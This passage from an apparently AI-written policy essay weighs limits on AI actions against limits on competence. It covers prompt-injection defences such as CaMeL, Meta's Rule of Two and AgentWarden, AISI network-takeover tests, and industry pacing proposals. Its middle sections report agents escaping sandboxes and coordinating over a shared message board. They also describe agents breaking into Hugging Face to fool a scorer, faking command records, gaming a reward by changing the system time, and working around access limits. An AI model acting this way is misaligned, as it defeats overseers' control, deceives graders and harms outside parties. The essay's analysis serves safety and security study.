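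Biology may not stay easy to filter. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change would affect the shell of a simple virus used in gene therapy. It had not trained them for this task, but they outperformed specialized protein models by reasoning about the biology. Their training data presumably included plenty of biology, so the test doesn't show what a filtered model could do. But it suggests that as general reasoning improves, developers will have to filter out more of a subject to keep a model from inferring what was removed, which will hinder legitimate research more.

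The same overlap causes problems for safeguards. Anthropic used to block only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer confident that this was enough for Fable 5, so it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry to the older model, including those from researchers working on cures. To address this, it checks who is asking and gives approved biologists a version without that restriction. Filtering the training data doesn't allow such exceptions, because every user gets the same model, which lacks the filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' separate database would allow exceptions for facts, but a company can't put general programming skill into a database and give access only to people it trusts.

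## Restricted interfaces in tests and incidents

A company that can't remove a model's hacking skill without ruining it as a programmer has to limit the model from outside. Most companies put the limits in the software that passes on the model's commands or in the network where it runs. Researchers have tested several such designs, and investigators have described in detail how some real-world limits failed in 2026.

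### A plan that untrusted text can't change

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It is built on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow injected instructions, and is meant to limit the effects when it does.

Suppose a manager tells an assistant to email the quarterly report to the accountant, whose address is in Monday's meeting notes. Everyone at the meeting can edit the notes, so any of them could hide instructions there. An ordinary agent would read the notes and then decide what to do next, with the attacker's text in front of it. CaMeL splits up the work:

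1. One model sees only the manager's request and writes the whole plan as a short program.
2. A second model reads the notes and picks out the address. It has no tools, so all it can do is return a value.
3. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs the plan line by line. It labels each value with its source and with who may see it. As in ChainCaps, anything computed from these values inherits their restrictions.
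4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It then carries out the action, refuses it or asks the manager.

The plan might look like this:

```
notes = read_file("Monday notes")
address = extract(notes, "accountant's email address")
report = read_file("Quarterly report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

If the notes contain a hidden order to delete the manager's files, it has no effect, because no line of the program deletes anything. A subtler attacker could replace the accountant's address, which would leave the plan unchanged but send the report to the wrong person. The labels guard against this by showing that the address came from a document many people can edit and that the report is only for finance staff, so the interpreter stops and asks before sending it.

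Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while some of the material it reads contains an attacker's instructions. With CaMeL, the agent completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee against such attacks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. Almost none of the attacks on the agent's actions succeeded when it used CaMeL, but it needed nearly three times as many tokens.

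This is probably the best evidence the defenders of restrictions have. The guarantee doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so a more persuasive injection doesn't help the attacker get around it. But it does depend on the policies someone has to write and on an interpreter that may have flaws. CaMeL also trusts the user's request. In Anthropic's exercise, where an employee pasted in an attacker's prompt, the plan would have included the theft, and only a policy against sending out credentials would have stopped it. Nor does CaMeL protect the text the user reads. An attacker can still make the second model summarize the notes falsely, and the manager may act on the summary.

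CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance. It works badly for reasonable requests such as "do whatever the notes ask". Agents that work by looking at a screen constantly face this problem, because the next click depends on what appears. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan with branches for the screens it might meet, before it saw any of them. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work, this kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. With this kind of restriction, agents therefore lost at least two-fifths of their performance on these more open-ended tasks, compared with a twelfth on the office tasks. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could doctor the screen to push the agent onto a branch meant for other circumstances.

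### Two properties out of three

CaMeL needs a special interpreter, whereas Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for any agent. Until somebody can reliably detect prompt injections, it says, an agent that works unsupervised should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can get at sensitive systems or private data.
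- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An email assistant with all three can read a spam message, follow the instructions hidden in it, collect the user's private mail and send it to the attacker. If the developer takes away any one property, the chain breaks. Meta gives three more examples:

| Agent | Keeps | Gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Web search and the user's private details | Booking or paying without the user's confirmation |
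| Web research assistant | The open web and freedom to send requests anywhere | Private data beyond what is in the prompt |
| Internal coding agent | Live company systems and the power to change them | Text from untrusted authors |

The rule is less strict than it looks, because it forbids only one of the eight possible combinations of the three properties. It doesn't require a weaker model or even a short list of tools. The coding agent is the most interesting case because it keeps both its actions and its credentials, while its developers limit what it reads.

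An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. It could research a question on the open web, then permanently lose its connection before it opens the company's files. The order matters because an attacker's text already in the agent's memory does no harm if the agent can't send anything out. But an agent that saves notes could carry the attacker's instructions into a later session, where it has a different pair of properties, so a developer would have to treat those notes as untrusted input.

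Meta acknowledges that the rule covers only the worst results of prompt injection, not agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. In the PocketOS incident, for example, no attacker had planted text for the agent to read, as far as anyone has reported, so the agent could have obeyed the rule and still deleted the database. Meta also admits that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that some popular uses, such as agents working in the background, are hard to fit into the rule.

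### The same model with fewer tools

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both restrict how an agent combines its inputs, data and actions. A simpler idea is to take away the tools it doesn't need. Sidik and Rokach (2026) tried this in *Beyond Static Sandboxing* on OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal agents. OpenClaw offers an agent 15 or more tools whatever its task. An agent summarizing a document needs perhaps one of them, but it can also run commands on the computer and start other agents.

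Sidik and Rokach's system, AgentWarden, infers the type of task from the user's first message and offers only suitable tools, such as a set of four for a summary. A separate checker inspects each tool call before it runs. They tested DeepSeek-chat on AgentDojo with and without this protection, using 97 tasks and 949 attacks.

| | Without AgentWarden | With AgentWarden |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 90.7% | 89.7% |
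| Tasks completed under attack | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 90.3% | 88.9% |

The protection reduced the number of completed tasks by one, out of 97, and stopped about 13 of 949 attacks. In the banking tasks, attackers succeeded 92.4% of the time with or without it.

Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in the text an agent reads, while AgentWarden governs the calls the agent makes. In the banking result, the problem seems to be that an agent needs the payment tool to pay bills, and a thief needs only that same tool. CaMeL does much better on the same benchmark because it also checks where the account number came from.

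Removing tools works far better when an attack needs a tool that the task doesn't. In a separate run of 500 tasks, AgentWarden blocked all 70 attempts to run commands and all eight attempts to start other agents, but it also blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. Of the 100 hostile tasks in that run, the checker stopped 38 and the model refused 54. In a smaller test, the less competent model was the one that needed the restriction. A prompt injection led a small Qwen model to issue a dangerous command that DeepSeek refused to issue, and AgentWarden blocked the command.

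The experiment has two weaknesses. It switched the shorter tool list and the checker on together, so the AgentDojo figures don't show what the list did alone. Also, results on one safety benchmark carry over poorly to others. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on four safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings of the models was 0.10, no better than chance, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

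### A hardened network and a better model

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges test how well a boundary holds when a capable model attacks it on purpose, whereas prompt injection tests how well it holds when someone deceives the model. The ranges are simulated company networks that the model tries to take over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small and weakly defended network.

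By December, the institute had a much harder network, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as having stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's builders had listed the likely threats and reviewed the design against them, as a careful company would.

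GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and the gap between it and the Astra models is far too wide to be chance. The 12 successes don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

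Sol's two successors got past the network's own security controls, which protected the whole simulated company. This is about as close as anyone has come to a clean test of the sceptics' claim that restrictions stop working as models become more capable. Nobody loosened a permission between the models' attempts, yet Sol failed every time and both successors succeeded every time. The newer models may also be more persistent than Sol, so competence may not be the only difference, but Sol's failures show that a less able model would not have got in.

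Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the safeguards against hacking that users of the public versions would face, no security team was watching, and a setup mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. These runs can't show whether the models would have won with fewer resources, that is, without the extra access.

The absence of a security team may matter more. AISI's trends report notes that cyber ranges generally lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation by the security company Irregular, scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% for evasion and Sol at 51%. If that score reflects how well a model avoids being noticed, Astra had become much better at breaking in but hardly any better at staying hidden. Irregular also found that Astra could exploit serious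 flaws in a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. Monitoring by people who respond to alarms may therefore hold up better than barriers to access, at least for now. It would be useful to repeat the Zero Energy test with defenders.

Limiting the model to writing text would have prevented the takeover, because it couldn't have logged in to anything. But it could still have described the way in to a reader able to use it.

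### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the AISI test, people told the models to break into a network built for the purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real network belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to touch it.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each must attack a piece of software through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves success. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone, without internet access. The fullest account of their behavior is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, another safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered one another through a shared message board, where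 they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to one worker to control across several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours.

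Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, recounts in a summary of the report that within four hours the group had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they got the flag and disqualify them. They broke into Hugging Face hoping that data there would show them how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the forged flags would have passed.

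The agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought the group's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part.

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies from these agents but isn't confident that it would have. The main figures are probably sound, because they come largely from counting messages and tracing them to the agents that wrote them, but the account of motives depends more on the AI-written summaries.

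### Which limits failed and which had never existed

Several of the limits that OpenAI and Hugging Face relied on were weaker than they looked, and some weren't there at all.

| Assumed limit | What happened | What lay beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't communicate with one another | It didn't exist, because all of them used the same service to install software | The findings of about 1,200 agents |
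| An agent can't leave its sandbox | It gave way at least twice on July 9 | The virtual machine around the sandbox |
| Agents have no internet access | The direct route stayed shut, but the software service had a flaw and led outside | The public internet |
| Only their owners can use Hugging Face accounts | It didn't exist for some accounts, whose credentials were already public | Permission to upload data |
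| Uploaded data can't control Hugging Face's servers | It gave way because of flaws in how the servers processed the data | Production credentials, private data and code |

The lack of separation between agents is the most instructive flaw. The agents could start the message board using only their permissions for installing software, because the service wasn't designed to keep its users apart. In this environment, permission to install a package also let an agent leave a note for 1,200 others, even though "install a package" looks harmless on a list of permitted actions.

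When agents share their findings, one agent's lucky discovery becomes available to all of them. If each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out, and their chances are independent, a lone agent will almost certainly fail. Among 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets out, and it can then tell the rest. Something similar happened at Hugging Face. A single agent found working credentials and, the next morning, the first way to make the company's servers disclose private data. Hundreds of other agents followed. One of them ran on Sol, the model that never solved Zero Energy, and it ran code on Hugging Face's live servers by repeating a method that another agent had found. Hugging Face may have been an easier target, but testing a model alone is clearly a poor guide to what it can do when other agents share their findings with it.

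Staff also had several chances to stop the agents. By late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and getting online. On June 27, an alert led staff to another ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating the same way, and they decided not to stop it. On July 5, after the software service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. The new message board appeared a day later. OpenAI halted the tests only after another alert on July 19, which also revealed that agents had got into its own research systems. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

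The record those people would have read was also less reliable than they might have assumed. Some agents learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials aimed at the automatic scorer, not at people. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's count, unless the two are describing different runs or records.

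### What would have prevented it

A less competent model would almost certainly not have broken into Hugging Face, since the attack depended on finding unreported flaws. But it might well have started a message board, which took curiosity more than skill. Weakening the model would also have defeated the purpose of OpenAI's test, which was to find out how well the model could hack.

Limiting the agents' actions looks more promising. If OpenAI had installed the necessary software in advance and disconnected the service, the agents would have lost both their message board and their route to the internet. OpenAI has since done roughly this, removing the service from these research environments and at first blocking all outgoing traffic. This might not have been enough in July. Two agents had already broken out of their sandboxes into the surrounding machine, and nobody knows what they would have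 tried next if the easy route had been closed.

OpenAI's repairs of July 5 and 6 were in effect an unplanned test of giving agents fewer resources. The repairs removed a credential that many agents shared, blocked the known flaws and restricted the requests that agents could make. The agents were communicating again by July 8 and had found a new flaw by the following night. Removing some resources while leaving the service in place delayed the agents by about two days.

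The exposed Hugging Face credentials were probably a more important resource. Agents also tried to create their own accounts, but OpenAI has seen no sign that they succeeded. Without somebody else's credentials, they might have had no way to upload anything. OpenAI couldn't have removed the exposed credentials from the web, but their owners could have revoked them.

OpenAI also gave its agents different reasoning budgets, some far larger than its customers can buy, and agents with larger budgets were more likely to end up on the message board. Smaller budgets would have reduced the number of participants, but the evidence doesn't show whether they would have kept every agent off the board, and it took only one agent to find the way in.

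The tasks may have mattered more than any of this. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for a way around them.

Training had also taught the research model to look for ways around restrictions. In one training exercise, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that it had more control over its computer than anyone intended, used that control to change the time and received its reward. This is evidence against the hope that narrow interfaces will keep a system from trying to do more than they allow. If developers forbid an action that the task requires and then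 reward success, they are training the system to get around the restriction.

Better instructions might have helped a good deal. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that its customers get. At that rate, about seven agents would have attacked instead of 700. It is unclear whether seven would have got in, since the agents relied so heavily on one another's discoveries. OpenAI also expects that the filters it normally runs would have flagged the attack. METR thought it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions, but didn't investigate because its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

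AISI had reached a similar point after its agents misused internet access that it had given them on purpose, whereas OpenAI believed its agents had none. After pausing its riskiest tests, the institute tightened that access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most of its testing could resume around the start of October.

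OpenAI now wants several independent controls for each security goal, on the assumption that any one of them may fail. In July, the controls separating the agents from each other and from outside systems both depended on the service that installed the agents' software, so a weakness in one program defeated both.

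## Whether either limit survives pressure to remove it

At OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents got past limits that their owners wanted to keep. Owners also lift limits themselves. A company that finds its agent too slow can drop a review step or give it a password, and a developer that is losing customers can release a model it had held back.

### Why agents sell better

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the best-known argument that people will keep doing this. The argument is partly about money and partly about intelligence.

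The economic half starts from customers' preference for results over advice. A driver would rather be at the destination than be told the best route, and an investor would rather have the profit than excellent advice about a share. Waiting for a person also becomes a bigger handicap as the software improves. Gwern cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the steps that stay slow take up more of the total time. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading firm's decisions, no improvement to the software can make those decisions more than twice as fast.

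Suppose an agent works on a job for 50 minutes and a person then spends 10 minutes checking the work. Dropping the check would save a sixth of the total time. If a new model works ten times faster, the job takes 5 minutes and the check still takes 10, so dropping the check would save two-thirds of the time and be much more tempting.

Reviewers can also start to do harm. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Because chess has a clear winner, everyone could see when the human had become a liability. Office work has no such clear measure of success, so an agent's owner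 could easily drop the reviewer too early.

Gwern accepts that laws, or fear of rare disasters, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to remain.

### Why agents might also be cleverer

Gwern also claims that a system learns better if it can choose its own data, computations and experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs roughly 1,000 tests if it chooses doses at random, but only ten if it picks each dose to halve the remaining range.

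Gwern's main example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It first learned to predict moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which took it into positions that no human game had reached.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This is the earlier point about reach in reverse, since adding an action never takes away a plan. The proof assumes the agent has learned when not to act, and it doesn't show that the agent is as safe as the tool.

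The weakness of this half of the argument is that many of the things Gwern counts as actions happen entirely inside the computer. One example is selecting which words in a sentence to focus on, which modern translation systems do constantly, though they only translate. A developer can allow all of these actions, let the model practice in simulated environments, and then sell a version that can only write text. So the argument gives developers a strong reason to let systems act during training, but a weaker reason to let a customer's copy log in to accounts. It applies to finished products mainly when they need to look things up or run experiments as they work.

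### Barak's forklift

The computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) that an ordinary person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no plans of its own. Likewise, anyone using a model trained to predict text can draw on its intelligence.

Barak estimated that training on prediction took 99.9% of the computing used to build a system like GPT-3.5, and that a small amount of further training turned the predictor into a chatbot. He thought this was unavoidable at that scale, because nobody could train a model for 3.6 trillion steps if it had to act and wait for a reward at each one. He didn't deny that people would build agents, or claim that tools would be worth as much as agents.

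Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in the comments that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, much as Tallinn had said of tools, and that competition pushes people to do it. Barak had already granted the first point. If Barak is right about where intelligence comes from, a system restricted to answering questions at least loses little of its intelligence.

### How developers train models now

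Training has since moved a long way toward Gwern's picture. Developers now follow prediction training with large amounts of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its gains came entirely from later training. According to the vendor blog Digital Applied, the software company Cursor used more computing on later training for its coding model Composer 1.5 than went into the base model's original training, far above Barak's 0.1%.

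Cursor also trains its models on their interactions with real users, and has used earlier models to set up the practice environments for later ones. This is close to what Gwern described. Choosing experiments well would also be valuable, since Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of the research computing budget at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

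But models still get much of their ability from prediction. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares how much a model can learn per token from prediction and from reinforcement learning. Late in its training, a predictor gets about 3 bits of information from every token of text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempting a long task may write 10,000 tokens, or even a million, before it receives a success-or-failure signal, which carries at most one bit. The essay suggests that reinforcement learning therefore makes models very skilled at the tasks developers choose, while their breadth comes from prediction.

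Two newer results fit this. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that Cursor's next model did better at reinforcement learning when it had first become better at prediction. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between prediction and reinforcement learning. For a tiny model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the computing budget grew.

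Barak was right that agents depend on a predictor, but the proportions he gave are out of date, which affects how long a limit on actions lasts. In 2023, a company that wanted an agent had to build it around a model trained mainly to write text. Today's leading models have already been trained to take actions, so a chat-only version is an agent with its tools disconnected, and whoever controls the settings can reconnect them in an afternoon.

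### What users do with a permission request

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because careful users would approve just as many if 93% of the requests were harmless. The more worrying finding is that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, starting within weeks of the launch.

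Anthropic responded by having Claude run commands in a sandbox, where it could write only to the project's own files and had no network access by default. Claude seldom had to ask for permission there, so the number of requests fell by 84% and developers could give each one more thought.

Experienced users let Claude proceed automatically about twice as often as beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. They have moved from approving steps to watching for trouble. Anthropic expects this monitoring to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and work in groups. It has also automated some approvals, using a system that stops about 83% of overeager actions before they happen.

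Reliability problems, not just competition, can lead developers to loosen limits. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, and no program outside could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the part that directs the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. It says this had minimal effect on security.

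The largest change is within Anthropic, which now routinely gives Claude access to internal services that it once withheld. Its explanation, which is much like Gwern's economic argument, is that agents can now do work that used to take a person or a team, so a company gives up more by not using them.

### What developers of agents say

For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agent products. Many made their agents safer by reducing their agency. They limited the agents' tools, narrowed their goals or fixed their steps in advance, and one team replaced an adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Twelve developers described a trade-off between such measures and performance. One said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued" the product is.

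Developers mentioned engineering work and time pressure more often than performance. Twenty-two mentioned the work that safeguards require, and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen said that some risks lay in parts built by other teams or outside their responsibility, so a limit may be missing because nobody thought it was their job.

The interviews also contain evidence against Gwern, because customers don't always want agents to have more freedom. Some of IBM's clients worried about personal details reaching outside tools, and 11 developers prioritized risks that could get the company into legal trouble. An agent that behaves differently each time is hard to repair and sell, so a fixed workflow can make more commercial sense. These are self-reports from one company, and Lee and colleagues recruited people who had already worked on such risks, so developers elsewhere may well be less cautious.

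### When a firm boundary permits wider use

Defenders of restrictions can reply that the right kind of limit makes an agent more useful. For example, Anthropic provides a closed environment for Claude Code so that the agent can run without anyone approving its steps.

Microsoft came to this view after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. The agent twice worked around a limit although nobody had attacked it. In one early test, its short-lived access token expired. It read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and got a researcher to complete it, then saved the new tokens for later. Another time, it had no tool for reading images, so when somebody asked it to interpret a screenshot, it found a free service online and uploaded the picture to it.

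Microsoft then moved the controls to where the agent can't reach them. The agent can do anything inside its own virtual machine, but outgoing traffic is blocked unless a rule allows it. When a program in the machine needs a password, it gets a placeholder. A checkpoint outside the machine exchanges the placeholder for a real credential, which works for only one request to one destination.

These restrictions are meant to let the agent do more on its own, but so far they have only partly done so. The agent can read data and investigate an incident without supervision, but a person must still approve every change it makes, and deletions are blocked. Microsoft is building a separate checker to let low-risk changes through, and calls this the least settled part of the design. It learned why from an incident in which the agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual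 machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because it remembered a similar case that had been safe. The agent had valid access, so limits on its credentials would not have prevented the mistake.

A boundary pays for itself when it saves more in accident costs than it loses in prevented work. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks a day, each worth $5, and causes an accident once in 10,000 tasks. An accident costs $1 million with full access but $1,000 behind a boundary that also prevents a tenth of the tasks.

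| | Value of work per day | Expected accident cost per day | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | $5,000 | $100,000 | −$95,000 |
| Behind the boundary | $4,500 | $90 | $4,410 |

The company can use this agent only because of the boundary. If a better model has an accident once in 10 million tasks, the expected accident cost with full access falls to $100 a day and the net value rises to $4,900. The boundary now saves about $100 a day but costs $500 a day in lost work, so a company that counts only its own money will remove it.

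Both views are therefore right at different times. A boundary makes an unreliable agent usable, then looks like a waste of money once the agent has become reliable. The calculation also leaves out harm to outsiders. OpenAI's tests in July damaged Hugging Face as well as OpenAI, and a company that doesn't pay for such damage will drop its boundaries too soon. An operator can make a boundary more likely to last by reducing the work it blocks. Microsoft's placeholders, for example, still let programs log in when they need to.

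### The pressure on competence

Limiting a model's competence conflicts with selling it more than limiting its actions does. An agent can often do most of its job with its actions restricted, but customers pay for the model's ability, and a general reduction in ability affects every task.

Competitors make a limit on competence harder to maintain. The best models with published weights are only months behind the leaders, and rivals can build on them, as Cursor did when it made Composer 2 from the open model Kimi K2.5. So a leading developer that withholds a skill delays its spread by roughly the length of its lead. If the developer stops work for longer than that, it loses the lead.

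A delay can still be useful if defenders use the time to strengthen their systems, as Anthropic intended with Claude Mythos Preview. The company said in May that it expected to release similar models more widely as defenders did so. Anthropic had never presented the limit as permanent, so the June release is weak evidence that commercial pressure ended the limit and better evidence that limits of this kind last for months.

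Commercial pressure sometimes favors caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

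### Proposals to slow everyone down

If no company can slow down alone, they might do it together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each value slowing down together at 3, racing each other at 2, racing while the rival slows at 4, and slowing while the rival races at 1. Whatever the rival does, a company gains a point by racing, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. A penalty of more than one point for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company, if someone could detect the racing.

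More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies took much the same view in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published in July 2026. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to set a common pace. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI supported the letter as a company.

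Amodei's November essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Amodei still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

Anthropic has begun to apply a weaker version to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The prisoner's dilemma would predict the gap between 14 days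 and 60, since a company can accept a much longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Investors didn't punish even the short wait, and Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's price is little evidence of how they would react to a lasting slowdown.

Axios' *First look* describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040 through an international deal that includes a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies would have to be open about everything except their models' weights, so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo, who wrote the plan with five others, said it was worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

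OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favorably when Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September. Policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Amodei's November plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. One opponent, Karpf (2026), agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his first call.

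Open models are another point of dispute. Parekh says that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. A slowdown that covered only companies with private models would let open models catch up, but one that covered both would restrict developers who were not racing to build the most advanced models. Anthropic said in July that it had never advocated a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026).

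### Who can impose a limit, and who can check it

How long a limit lasts also depends on how many people can lift it and whether anyone else would notice.

| Who | Ways to limit actions | Ways to limit competence | What they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Refuse permissions, share only one folder | Choose a weaker model | Their own settings |
| Company using the agent | Set credentials, network access and approval rules | Choose a weaker model | Its own boundary, by attacking it |
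| Developer | Restrict the tools of a model it hosts | Filter data, delay training, withhold the model | Its own training and tests |
| State | Require access controls and audits | Cap computing power, require waiting periods | What inspectors, auditors and chip records reveal |

Almost anyone can limit an agent's actions without waiting for competitors or governments to agree. A company can give its agent a read-only password in an afternoon, but it can replace that with an administrator's password just as quickly, and outsiders probably won't know. Across thousands of companies, limits on actions are therefore likely to weaken unevenly, with some companies keeping strict ones for years.

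Only developers and states can do much to limit competence, and one developer can permanently end the limit for everybody by publishing a dangerous model's weights. A limit on actions is easier to restore, because a company that regrets giving an agent a password can cancel the password.

Limits on actions are also easier to check, at least for the owner. A company can tell its agent to contact a forbidden address and see whether the request fails. That test doesn't rule out other routes, and Microsoft found that its agent could carry out a blocked action through a different channel. Anthropic published the code of Claude Code's sandbox so others can inspect it. In Claude Cowork, however, isolating the agent also prevented customers' security software from monitoring it. Administrators can retrieve records afterward, but Anthropic admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

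An outsider who wants to check a limit on competence needs much more access. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from its products whether it waited 14 days before putting a new model to work on the next one. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. Even that may not be enough between countries. The United States and China would each need to inspect the other's data centers before either government could be confident that the other had slowed down.
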